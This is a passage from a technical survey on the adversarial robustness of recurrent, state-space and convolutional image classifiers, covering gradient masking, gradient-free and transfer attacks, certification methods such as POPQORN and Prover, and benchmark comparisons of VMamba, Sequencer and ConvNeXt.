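$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

This identity requires that the image does not affect the distribution of $t$. In a glimpse model, the image does affect where the model looks after the first glimpse. If $\pi(s \mid x)$ is the probability of a sequence of glimpse positions $s$, the full gradient of the average loss has a second term:

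$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[L(x,s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_x L(x,s) + L(x,s)\,\nabla_x \log \pi(s \mid x)\big]$$

The first term covers the model's input at the chosen positions, and the second covers how the pixels change those positions. An attacker who averages only the first term never tries to steer the model to the wrong positions. The second term is noisy, so estimating it takes many more runs. If accuracy keeps dropping as the number of runs per step rises, the accuracy measured with fewer runs was partly due to randomness.

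### Attacks that need no gradient

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the loss alone. The attacker draws $n$ random directions $v_i$, whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + c\,v_i) - L(x - c\,v_i)}{2c}\; v_i$$

The estimate then replaces the gradient in PGD. Each direction moves all the pixels at once by a small distance $c$. Multiplying by $v_i$ recovers each pixel's own effect, plus contributions from the other pixels that average out over many directions.

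If all 784 pixels of a digit have gradients of equal size, averaging over $n$ directions leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{783/n}$ times the gradient. The error is 28 times the gradient with one direction and 0.31 times with 8,192, but using 8,192 directions takes 16,384 evaluations of the network for every attack step. The estimate is worst for pixels with little influence, because the contributions from the other pixels are much larger than their own. A tester who suspects that masking hides the early rows of a digit should therefore perturb only those rows.

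The distance $c$ also affects whether SPSA can detect a change. For the saturated unit described earlier, a $c$ of 0.01 produces no change in single precision, while a $c$ of 0.2 produces a difference of about 0.0007. If SPSA finds errors that PGD missed, the cause was PGD's gradients.

A transfer attack computes perturbations on another network, so it does not use the target's gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls the success of black-box attacks where white-box attacks fail a strong indication of gradient masking. For a recurrent classifier, the perturbations can come from a convolutional network and from a second copy of the recurrent network trained from different starting weights. A failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness, because a white-box attack may still do far more damage, as it did to the network of Mądry and colleagues.

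### Adapting the attack to the model

Athalye and colleagues broke the seven defences by designing each attack for the way the defence spoiled the gradient. When a defence includes a step with no useful derivative, they run the real model forwards but replace that step with a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still leads to adversarial examples over many iterations. Using the smooth function in both directions was much less effective or failed completely.

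They add that this method can also improve the gradients of a network that is already differentiable. In an LSTM, for example, the backward pass could treat every gate's slope as at least 0.1, so that saturated gates still pass a signal. Alternatively, the forward rule of Deka and colleagues computes each perturbation from the current state. It never carries a gradient back through the sequence, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that long sequences can cause.

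The last check is AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, which makes results comparable between papers. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that searches for the nearest point where the label changes, and Square Attack, which tries random changes to square patches and needs only the network's output scores. AutoAttack found the errors that PGD had missed in Mamba. But three of its four attacks use gradients, so if a network's gradients are useless, only Square Attack is likely to work, and its square patches work better against convolutional filters than against a network that reads rows. AutoAttack therefore can't replace an attack designed for the model.

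Passing every check does not prove that a defence is robust, because an untried attack may still succeed, however many others have failed. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise researchers who treat the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues as a sufficient test. Some defences that add noise to the network show none of these signs, even though their apparent robustness comes from bad gradients.

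### What a certificate proves

Certification aims to prove that no adversarial example exists for a given image and perturbation budget, rather than search for one. The certifier computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of each other class. If the lower bound exceeds every upper bound, no perturbation within the budget can change the label.

Computing exact robust accuracy is infeasible for large networks. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that complete verification of rectifier networks is NP-complete, so most current methods are incomplete. They can prove that an image is safe, but an image they fail to certify may or may not be safe. The certified share of images is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses both kinds of bound to bracket the true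 value.

The simplest certifier passes a range for each hidden unit from step to step. The three-step network from the attack example, $h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$ with inputs 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, shows how. With a budget of 0.05, the first input lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and the tanh of those two values gives the range of the first state. The certifier multiplies that range by 0.9, adds the range of the next input, and applies tanh again:

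| Step | Range of the input | Range of the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.149 to 0.245 |
| 2 | −0.15 to −0.05 | −0.016 to 0.169 |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.036 to 0.293 |

The final state is positive throughout its range, so the label stays class A for every perturbation up to 0.05. With a single unit, these ranges are exact, and the proof works for perturbations up to almost 0.063, where the attack first succeeds.

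With two or more units, a separate range for each unit doesn't capture how the units change together. Suppose the recurrent weights rotate a two-number state by 45 degrees at each step, with no tanh. Rotation preserves length, so a disturbance never grows. But the width of each new range is 0.71 times the sum of the two old widths, so the ranges become 1.41 times as wide at every step. After 27 steps they are about 11,600 times their original width, which is too wide to be useful.

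### Linear bounds through time

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, keep track of these connections by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines. A rectifier unit whose input $v$ lies between −0.04 and 0.09, for example, has an output between $0.69v$ and $0.69v + 0.028$. The certifier starts from a class score and substitutes these lines backwards through the sequence, choosing the upper or lower line according to the sign of the weight in front of it. The result is a bound that is linear in the inputs, and its largest value within the budget is

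$$F_j \;\le\; k_j + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_t^\top x_t + \varepsilon\,\|a_t\|_1\big)$$

Here $k_j$ collects the constants, and $a_t$ takes the place of the gradient for input $t$. The last term has the same form as FGSM's estimate of the damage, but it is a guarantee because the lines hold over the whole range, not just near the original image.

The guarantee requires a gap between the two lines, but this gap makes the next state's range wider than necessary, which forces a wider gap at the next step. An LSTM makes this worse because it multiplies gates by other values, so the certifier has to enclose curved surfaces between planes.

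Ko and colleagues certified networks that read MNIST digits in 4 to 14 slices. The table gives average results for networks with 32 hidden units, alongside the average change in a successful attack:

| Network | Steps | Certified budget | Change found by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 |
| Plain RNN | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 |
| Plain RNN | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
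| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

For the LSTM, the attack needed changes about 13 times the certified budget with 4 steps and 32 times with 14. The certified budget halved while the attack's changes grew slightly larger, so the longer networks were probably harder to certify rather than easier to fool. Some of the gap also arose because the attack made larger changes than necessary. Deka and colleagues' row-reading network already misclassified most digits at 0.1, which suggests that changes well below 0.25 would have sufficed here too.

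### Tighter certifiers and longer sequences

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced a certifier called Prover. It fits each plane to sampled points on the curved surface, then shifts the plane until it lies entirely on one side of that surface. A refined version computes five candidate planes and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best proves the label being checked. When the first of seven slices was perturbed, the basic version took 65 seconds per image, the refined version took 348 and POPQORN took 2,160.

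When each pixel could change by up to 0.01, refined Prover certified 91 percent of correctly classified digits for a 32-unit LSTM with 4 slices, but only 63 percent with 7 slices. Making the network larger did not lower the certified share, which was 95 percent for 128 units with 4 slices.

When Ryou and colleagues perturbed one slice at a time, the early slices had the smallest certified budgets. They attribute this to approximation error, because error from the first slice passes through every later step. Ko and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in digits recorded as pen strokes. They reasoned that an early pen movement shifts everything drawn after it. Both explanations could be right for strokes, but only approximation error applies to image slices. A small certified budget for the top rows is therefore poor evidence that they are the most vulnerable, and the gradient with respect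 to those rows could even vanish.

Cert-RNN, from 2021, also improved on POPQORN, with tighter bounds on the products inside an LSTM, according to Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*. Their own certifier, DeepPrism, fits the upper and lower planes together so that the space between them is small. They compared it with Prover and RNN-Guard on one-layer, 32-unit LSTMs at a budget of 0.012:

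| Certifier | 4 slices | 7 slices |
|---|---|---|
| RNN-Guard | 40% | 7% |
| Prover, basic version | 45% | 14% |
| DeepPrism, basic version | 83% | 53% |

Refinement removes most of DeepPrism's lead. Lin and colleagues report that the two certifiers perform similarly once both combine several planes. With the finest division they tried, they certified 96 percent of digits at a budget of 0.014 and 64 percent at 0.020 for a two-layer LSTM with 4 slices. Attacks on MNIST commonly use budgets of 0.1 to 0.3, so these certificates cover changes at least five times smaller.

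A newer remedy is to split the problem into cases. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, pick a hidden unit whose input could be positive or negative and certify each case separately. Within each case a rectifier is exactly linear, so its gap disappears. In their worked example, the correct class is guaranteed a score of at least 0.18, but a rival could score up to 0.21, so the proof fails. After they split one unit, the correct class's minimum exceeds the rival's maximum in both cases (0.23 against 0.19, and 0.27 against 0.17), which completes the proof. They choose units by their estimated effect on the score and split early steps first, because tighter bounds at an early step also tighten the bounds at later steps.

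This method also works less well on longer sequences. For each of 50 CIFAR-10 images, Lin and Hong raised the perturbation budget until the proof failed without splitting, then tried splitting at that budget. For rectifier networks with 64 units, splitting made the proof succeed for 32 images when the sequence had 8 steps and 12 when it had 32. For tanh networks the numbers were 30 and 4. These counts are not certified accuracies, and Lin and Hong didn't check whether the original labels were correct. Their longest sequences, which were pen strokes, had 45 steps, whereas a digit read pixel by pixel has 784.

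Bounds don't have to keep loosening if the update shrinks differences. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that apply one update to a fixed input until the state stops changing, which amounts to infinitely many steps with shared weights. It proves that the ranges settle at finite values if, in every row of the recurrent matrix, the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries is less than one. The theorem doesn't carry over directly to sequence models, which get a new input at each step, but training a recurrent classifier under a similar restriction could make it easier to certify. The restriction could also shorten the classifier's memory.

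*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) instead uses a limit on how fast the output can change. If the correct class scores $m$ higher than any other, and that lead can't shrink by more than $K$ per unit of change in the input, no perturbation smaller than $m/K$ changes the label. Lim and colleagues base their safe distance on the same idea.

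In *STR-Cert*, Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024) extended certification to systems that recognise text in photographs, including two types that pass convolutional features through an LSTM. In one of these, the final stage merges repeated characters and deletes blanks, so changing the label at one position may not change the text. The certifier therefore has to check every combination of labels that the perturbation could produce. Shao and colleagues tested the systems on six datasets and report that the method scaled particularly well for the third type, a vision transformer with no recurrence.

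## Comparing recurrent and convolutional classifiers under the same attack

Certification methods can verify the robustness of LSTMs that classify digits, but the recurrent networks that classify photographs are far larger, and the evidence on their robustness comes from attacks. If a recurrent network is more accurate than a convolutional one under the same attack, it may have fewer adversarial examples, or the attack may have missed more of them.

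### What has to match

Many things besides recurrence affect robust accuracy, including model size and training method. In tests by Tatsunami and Taki, the smallest version of Swin, a transformer, was 7.3 percent accurate under PGD, while a version with three times as many weights was 21.3 percent accurate. *EasyRobust* (2025), which describes a toolkit for training robust classifiers, compares several adversarially trained copies of ResNet-50. The toolkit's copy was 6.3 and 8.7 points more accurate under attack than copies trained with two faster methods.

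A fair comparison trains both networks on the same images with the same training procedure, including the number of passes over the data and any blending of images or erasing of parts of them. The networks should also have similar clean accuracy, because robust accuracy cannot exceed it.

Recurrent and convolutional classifiers are hard to match in both size and computation. Sequencer, an LSTM classifier, does about twice as much arithmetic per weight as the convolutional network ConvNeXt. A tester can compare Sequencer with two versions of ConvNeXt, one with the same number of weights and one that needs the same amount of computation.

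The attack should use the same images, budget, number of steps and step size for both networks. Even then, it may be weaker against one network, because PGD depends on useful gradients. So the tester should also adapt the attack to each network and report the lowest accuracy found for each.

Shabtay and colleagues came close to this design when they compared VMamba with transformers as image encoders in models that match images with text. They trained all the models on the same 12 million image-text pairs, with the same schedule and about 86 million weights in each image encoder. However, the models also differed in their text encoders, which were Mamba for the VMamba models and LLaMA for the transformer models. They tested robustness on unusual photographs and drawings, but not against attacks.

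### LSTMs and ConvNeXt on ImageNet

Tatsunami and Taki attacked Sequencer and ConvNeXt using FGSM and PGD with a maximum perturbation of 1/255. PGD took five steps of 0.5/255. Both kinds of network were trained only on ImageNet. The table also includes figures from earlier work for RVT, a transformer designed for robustness. It gives computation in billions of operations per image.

| Network | Weights | Computation | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
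|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequencer2D-S | 28M | 8.4 | 82.3% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| Sequencer2D-L | 54M | 16.6 | 83.4% | 53.1% | 30.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29M | 4.5 | 82.1% | 37.8% | 10.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50M | 8.7 | 83.1% | 46.1% | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89M | 15.4 | 83.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |
| RVT-S | 23M | 4.7 | 81.9% | 51.8% | 28.2% |
| RVT-B | 92M | 17.7 | 82.6% | 53.0% | 29.9% |

With similar numbers of weights, Sequencer2D-L kept 13.2 points more accuracy under PGD than ConvNeXt-S, and Sequencer2D-S kept 14.5 points more than ConvNeXt-T. In both pairs, Sequencer used nearly twice the computation. When the models are matched by computation, Sequencer2D-S leads ConvNeXt-S by 7.3 points, about half its lead over ConvNeXt-T. Sequencer2D-L still leads ConvNeXt-B by 12.6 points, even though ConvNeXt-B has many more weights. The extra computation therefore explains some of the difference but probably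 not all of it.

However, recurrence isn't necessary for these scores. RVT-S beat Sequencer2D-S under both attacks with about half the computation, and RVT-B came within a point of Sequencer2D-L. Swin-T and RVT-S, two transformers of similar size, differ by about 21 points under PGD, so a 13-point gap between an LSTM network and a convolutional one could easily come from design choices other than recurrence.

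The attack was also weak. Its budget was a quarter of the 4/255 that researchers commonly use for ImageNet, and five steps are few for a network whose gradient passes through hundreds of LSTM updates. PGD's four extra steps removed 42 percent of the accuracy that Sequencer2D-L had kept under FGSM, compared with 62 percent for ConvNeXt-S. This could be because Sequencer has fewer adversarial examples within the budget, or because its gradients are less useful for finding them. Tatsunami and Taki did not report a longer attack or a gradient-free one, either of which could help show which explanation is right.

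### VMamba, Vim and transformers

In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) ran the same two attacks on state-space models, with the same budget and PGD steps. They compared VMamba mainly with Swin, which has similar clean accuracy and also shrinks its grid of patches in stages.

| Size | VMamba, FGSM | Swin, FGSM | VMamba, PGD | Swin, PGD |
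|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (tiny) | 48.6% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| S (small) | 53.4% | 45.9% | 34.5% | 18.3% |
| B (base) | 53.9% | 49.8% | 33.8% | 21.6% |

VMamba's lead over Swin under PGD falls from 21.0 points in the smallest models to 12.2 in the largest. Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba's robustness scales poorly, but VMamba still gained about 5 points between its smallest and largest versions. The lead shrank because Swin gained 14.

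Du and colleagues did not test a convolutional network, but their PGD results for Swin are within 0.3 points of those Tatsunami and Taki list, so the two attacks were probably equivalent. Assuming they were, VMamba-T's score of 28.3 percent was nearly 18 points above ConvNeXt-T's and about 3 above Sequencer2D-S's.

Vim allows a closer comparison with a transformer because it keeps the layout of a plain vision transformer but replaces attention with Mamba blocks that scan in two directions. The small Vim had 80.5 percent accuracy on clean images and 36.1 percent under PGD, while the small DeiT, a transformer with that layout, had 79.8 and 16.4 percent. A version of Vim whose patches overlap by half has a sequence almost four times as long, and its accuracy under PGD was 41.4 percent. The longer sequence evidently didn't make Vim easier to attack, at least with five-step PGD.

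In a second test, Du and colleagues used Patch-Fool, an attack that changes only a few patches of a picture but doesn't limit how much each pixel in them can change. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5 percent of the picture. The attack ran for 250 steps on 2,500 pictures, with randomly chosen patches.

| Network | Clean | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 83.1% | 50.7% | 24.8% | 11.5% |
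| Swin-T | 81.5% | 40.3% | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| VMamba-B | 83.7% | 59.7% | 30.8% | 10.2% |
| Swin-B | 84.5% | 43.7% | 15.7% | 2.2% |
| Vim, small | 84.7% | 63.5% | 45.1% | 21.0% |
| DeiT, small | 81.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The state-space models did better at every number of attacked patches, though VMamba-T still misclassified about half of the images when one patch was attacked. Patch-Fool came out of research on the weaknesses of vision transformers, so it may be more effective against them. Overlapping patches had helped Vim under PGD, but under Patch-Fool they lowered its accuracy with one attacked patch from 63.5 to 55.2 percent, probably because each attacked region then enters several of the model's patches.

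Du and colleagues also attacked each of the 196 positions separately, on 500 pictures, and found that VMamba-T was most vulnerable near the centre. VMamba's four routes start and end at corners of the grid and reach the centre about halfway through, which contradicts their suggestion that the scan generally finishes there. A simpler explanation is that the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the middle. However, Swin's results were more irregular and didn't show the same weakness near the centre, so the object's position may not fully explain the pattern.

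### Switching off parts of the gradient

To find out why VMamba resisted PGD, Du and colleagues repeated the attack while blocking parts of the gradient. In a Mamba layer, the input $x$ affects the loss directly and through the three quantities that the layer computes from it, $B$, $C$ and the step size $\Delta$:

$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial B}\frac{dB}{dx} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial C}\frac{dC}{dx} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta}\frac{d\Delta}{dx}$$

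The first term treats $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ as fixed. Blocking the gradient of $B$ removes the second term from the attacker's calculation, but the network still computes $B$ from the image and gives the same scores.

The table shows VMamba's accuracy under each version of the attack. The last row is a second version of the base model.

| Model | Full gradient | Without $B$ | Without $C$ | Without $\Delta$ |
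|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 28.3% | 32.7% | 29.6% | 31.9% |
| VMamba-S | 34.5% | 45.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% |
| VMamba-B | 33.8% | 41.8% | 42.9% | 23.2% |
| VMamba-B* | 34.7% | 42.6% | 42.4% | 25.5% |

Blocking the gradient of $A$, the matrix that sets how the state decays, changed nothing in any model. $A$ is a trained weight that doesn't depend on the picture, so it contributes no term to the equation, and blocking its gradient couldn't have affected the attack. Du and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that PGD has trouble estimating that gradient, which might help stabilise the model.

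They also conclude that $B$ and $C$ are the main sources of VMamba's vulnerability, because blocking either gradient usually raised accuracy. The experiment shows that the path through $B$ carries useful information for PGD, but not that it causes the vulnerability. An attacker who drops a correct term from the gradient generally gets a worse direction, so the attack misses more errors, but the errors still exist. To test whether the path causes the vulnerability, a researcher would have to train a version of VMamba with a fixed $B$ and attack that. Qi and colleagues attacked ordinarily trained models with fixed weights, and AutoAttack reduced those to zero accuracy as well, so an input-dependent $B$ isn't necessary for failure.

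The most important result is that accuracy in the three larger models fell when the attacker ignored the path through $\Delta$. Du and colleagues call this a defensive capability and recommend strengthening it. But an attacker can ignore any part of the gradient, so a defence that depends on the attacker using all of it is gradient masking. VMamba-B's robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 23.2 percent, not 33.8 percent. It would be lower still if an image counted as correct only when both versions of the attack failed on it.

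The gradient path through $\Delta$ may mislead PGD because $\Delta$ enters the state update through an exponential, and its effect multiplies along the scan. The gradient at the original image could then be a poor guide even half a pixel step away. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the same path helped the attack on VMamba-T.

With the better attack, VMamba-B's lead over Swin-B shrinks from 12.2 points to at most 1.6. The small model's lead shrinks from 16.2 points to 9.5, while the tiny model's stays at 21. Nobody searched for a better attack on Swin in the same way, so its accuracy might also be lower than the 21.6 percent in the table. Sequencer's lead over ConvNeXt was measured with the same kind of five-step attack and could be too large for the same reason.

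### ConvNeXt, ResNet and VMamba in one test

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) attacked convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models. They used easier ImageNet pictures, on which most of the networks have about 97 percent clean accuracy, so their percentages are not directly comparable with results from the full test set.

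| Network | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 42.9% | 24.0% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 36.4% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.5% | 29.7% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Swin-T | 28.9% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| VMamba-B | 51.2% | 33.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 51.3% | 31.0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Swin-B | 54.8% | 30.1% | 9.8% | 0.7% |

PGD with a budget of 4/255, small enough that the altered picture still looks the same to most people, reduced every network in the table to less than 1 percent accuracy. With a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, it reduced nearly all of them to zero. VMamba with standard training therefore shares the weakness of convolutional networks to small perturbations.

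The FGSM results look very different, but they are a poor measure of robustness. A perturbation that stays within 2/255 also stays within 8/255. Since PGD at 2/255 left VMamba-T with 5.2 percent accuracy, its true robust accuracy at 8/255 can't be higher than that, but FGSM left it with 42.9 percent. One large step overshoots many adversarial examples that lie close to the original image. VMamba-T's 6.5-point lead over ConvNeXt-T under FGSM may reflect only how quickly each network's gradient changes along that step.

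Under PGD at 1/255, VMamba scores higher than ConvNeXt by 3.8 points in the tiny size and 2.1 in the base size. At 2/255, it scores about 3.6 points higher in both sizes. With roughly 5,000 test images, a 3.8-point gap is too large to be due to the choice of images. It could still come from differences in training, and comparing one trained copy of each network can't show how much the result varies between training runs.

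ResNet-50 was well below VMamba-T under FGSM but 5.7 points above it under PGD at 1/255. At 2/255, VMamba-T was ahead again. Malik and colleagues conclude that state-space models are more robust than ConvNeXt and the transformers at small budgets. This is true of VMamba against ConvNeXt, but MambaVision-T, a hybrid of Mamba blocks and attention, kept 18.4 percent accuracy at 1/255, less than either ConvNeXt-T or ResNet-50.

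VMamba's lead is also much smaller here than in the earlier tests at the same budget. The tiny ConvNeXt had 10.5 percent accuracy under PGD on the full ImageNet test set and 20.2 percent on these easier pictures. Swin-T also did better on the easier pictures, but VMamba-T fell from 28.3 to 24.0 percent. Malik and colleagues apparently used a newer version of VMamba than Du and colleagues, and the new design may be less robust. Their PGD may instead have been stronger, and the extra strength may matter more against VMamba, as one would expect if its gradients partly mislead a short attack. Running the same long attack on both versions would separate the two explanations.

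### Which networks make the same errors

If a perturbation computed on a convolutional network also fools a recurrent one, the two probably rely on some of the same patterns. Malik and colleagues measured this with MI-FGSM, an iterated version of FGSM that keeps a running average of past gradients:

$$g \leftarrow \mu g + \frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_1}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

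The parameter $\mu$ controls the strength of the averaging, which smooths out directions that matter only to the network under attack, so the perturbations tend to transfer better. The attack took 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. The table shows each target's accuracy after the attack; lower accuracy means that more of the errors transferred.

| Perturbations from | VMamba-T | ConvNeXt-T | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
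|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-S | 12.5% | 42.3% | 65.6% | 76.9% |
| VMamba-S, older version | 50.7% | 48.9% | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 43.6% | 18.0% | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% | 82.6% |
| ViT-S | 83.2% | 82.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

Perturbations transferred best between two sizes of the same design. Between designs, whether a network is recurrent or convolutional predicts little about how well perturbations transfer. Perturbations made on ConvNeXt-S fooled VMamba-T far more often than they fooled ResNet-50, even though ConvNeXt-S and ResNet-50 are both convolutional. They also fooled the new VMamba-T more often than perturbations made on the older VMamba-S did.

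Part of this is due to the source, since perturbations from ConvNeXt-S transfer well to many targets. Still, the new VMamba and ConvNeXt evidently share many errors. The cause may be the convolutions inside VMamba, the similar staged layout or similar training, but the transfer results alone can't show which. ViT-S, a plain vision transformer, shared fewer errors with the other three.

Du and colleagues saw a related pattern at the much smaller budget of 1/255. Among the transformers they used to craft attacks, Swin produced the ones that fooled VMamba most often, lowering VMamba-T's accuracy from 82.2 to 73.9 percent. Attacks crafted on DeiT were the most effective against Vim, lowering the small Vim's accuracy from 80.5 to 70.7 percent, while those crafted on Swin lowered it only to 78.2. Swin has a staged layout like VMamba's, and DeiT has a single-scale layout like Vim's, so layout seems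 to affect which errors two networks share, even when one uses attention and the other recurrence.

An attack can also use only the target's scores. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, tested several such attacks with at most 100 queries per picture. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded, so here a higher number means a more vulnerable network.

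| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vim, small | MambaVision-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| DIFAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 26.5% | 17.2% |
| CGAttack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 17.7% | 13.4% |
| MCGAttack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 32.1% | 20.9% |

ResNet-50 was the easiest target for all four attacks. Vim was more vulnerable than ConvNeXt to the first two but less vulnerable to the last two. CGAttack and MCGAttack start from what they learned by attacking other networks, so they may do better against targets that resemble those networks. The networks also differ in size, and 100 queries is a tight limit, so a low success rate does not prove robustness. Song and colleagues' own attack succeeded most often against every network. It uses an image editor to change the background, the weather or an object's material, which alters the image far more than a small change to each pixel.

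### Adversarial training on both sides

After ordinary training, both families have almost no robust accuracy at the usual budgets, so there is more room for differences after adversarial training. Qi and colleagues got misleading results from adversarial training on MNIST with some methods, but their CIFAR-10 results are more consistent. They trained small four-layer models that read each picture as 1,024 pixels, with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The table shows accuracy at the end of training.

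| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | PGD, PGD training | AutoAttack, PGD training | AutoAttack, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.6% | 64.5% | 35.7% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 75.9% | 64.7% | 37.1% | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| S5 | 70.3% | 53.7% | 31.1% | 28.7% | 25.7% |
| Mega | 79.0% | 72.1% | 30.7% | 25.3% | 37.0% |
| Mamba | 72.3% | 58.5% | 35.1% | 32.3% | 29.1% |

All five started from zero under AutoAttack and gained roughly 25 to 37 points, but most lost a lot of clean accuracy as a result. The results under PGD and AutoAttack are only 2 to 6 points apart, so the gain is mostly real.

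After PGD training, S4 was 10 points less accurate under PGD than the adversarially trained convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues, and 23 points less accurate on clean images. S4 kept 55 percent of its clean accuracy under attack, and the convolutional network kept 52 percent. Qi and colleagues attacked S4 with 10 steps rather than the 20 used on the convolutional network, which makes S4 look slightly better. Still, much of the gap in accuracy under attack seems to arise because a small model classifies photographs poorly when it reads them one pixel at a time, rather than because adversarial training works especially badly on recurrent networks.

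Mamba, whose weights depend on the input, did about as well as S4 and DSS, so this dependence brought no clear benefit. Adding attention, as Mega does, helped with TRADES training. Mega finished with 37.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 70.8 percent on clean images, both about 5 points or more above every other model. With PGD training, however, Mega overfitted to the attacks it trained on. Its accuracy under PGD peaked at 40.5 percent, then fell to 30.7 by the end, and it was the worst of the five models under AutoAttack.

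Qi and colleagues attribute the benefit of attention to how it rescales the difference between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. They built a simpler component that only does this rescaling, and report that it brought robustness close to that of the attention models without the overfitting. This supports their explanation, though any extra component can also make a small model better at the task.

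Malik and colleagues applied TRADES to larger networks that had already learned from ImageNet. Its full objective is:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and a larger $\beta$ gives robustness more weight relative to clean accuracy. In a 100-step PGD test with a budget of 8/255, VMamba-T was the most robust on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes at full resolution. Swin-T followed closely, and the tiny ViT was the least robust. But on CIFAR-10, ViT models did better than VMamba.

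Malik and colleagues point out that a CIFAR-10 picture contains far fewer patches than a larger photograph. If VMamba shrinks a 32-by-32 picture in the same proportions, its grid starts at 8 by 8 and ends as a single position, leaving nothing to scan. Reversals like this make a test on one dataset a weak basis for ranking architectures. This test also left out convolutional networks, so it can't show whether VMamba benefits more from adversarial training than ConvNeXt would.

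The usual test for adversarially trained ImageNet networks is AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on a fixed set of 5,000 images, and *EasyRobust* uses the same setup. At that budget, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L listed by Reznik and colleagues reached 60.1 percent accuracy, while the ordinary ConvNeXt-B and VMamba-B attacked by Malik and colleagues kept 0.2 and 0.4 percent. Adversarial training therefore matters far more at this budget than the choice between ConvNeXt and VMamba. To test whether recurrence adds any robustness, a researcher could train VMamba-T and ConvNeXt-T with the same adversarial recipe, run AutoAttack on both, and then repeat the attack on VMamba with the gradient through $\Delta$ blocked.

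## Testing whether a classifier relies on local texture

An attack can show that a classifier makes errors, but not which patterns in a picture determine the label. ConvNeXt and VMamba make many of the same errors, possibly because both rely on texture. A classifier that relies on texture chooses the class from small local patterns, such as fur or brickwork, rather than from the arrangement of the whole object. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images hinted that AlexNet does this. Later tests that try to separate local patterns from arrangement have given conflicting results on how much convolutional networks rely on texture.

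### Cue-conflict images

The best-known test gives a classifier images with two conflicting cues and counts how often its answers match each one. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried silhouettes and line drawings. People recognised these much better than convolutional networks did, but the networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have caused their errors. Geirhos and colleagues therefore merged pairs of photographs into images with more natural statistics.

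They started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also used 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The texture for an animal is usually its skin or fur, and the texture for "bottle" is a picture filled with bottles. A method called style transfer then combines an object picture $x_o$ with a texture picture $x_t$ by searching for an image $x$ that minimises

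$$a\,\|F(x)-F(x_o)\|^2 + b\sum_l \|G_l(x)-G_l(x_t)\|^2$$

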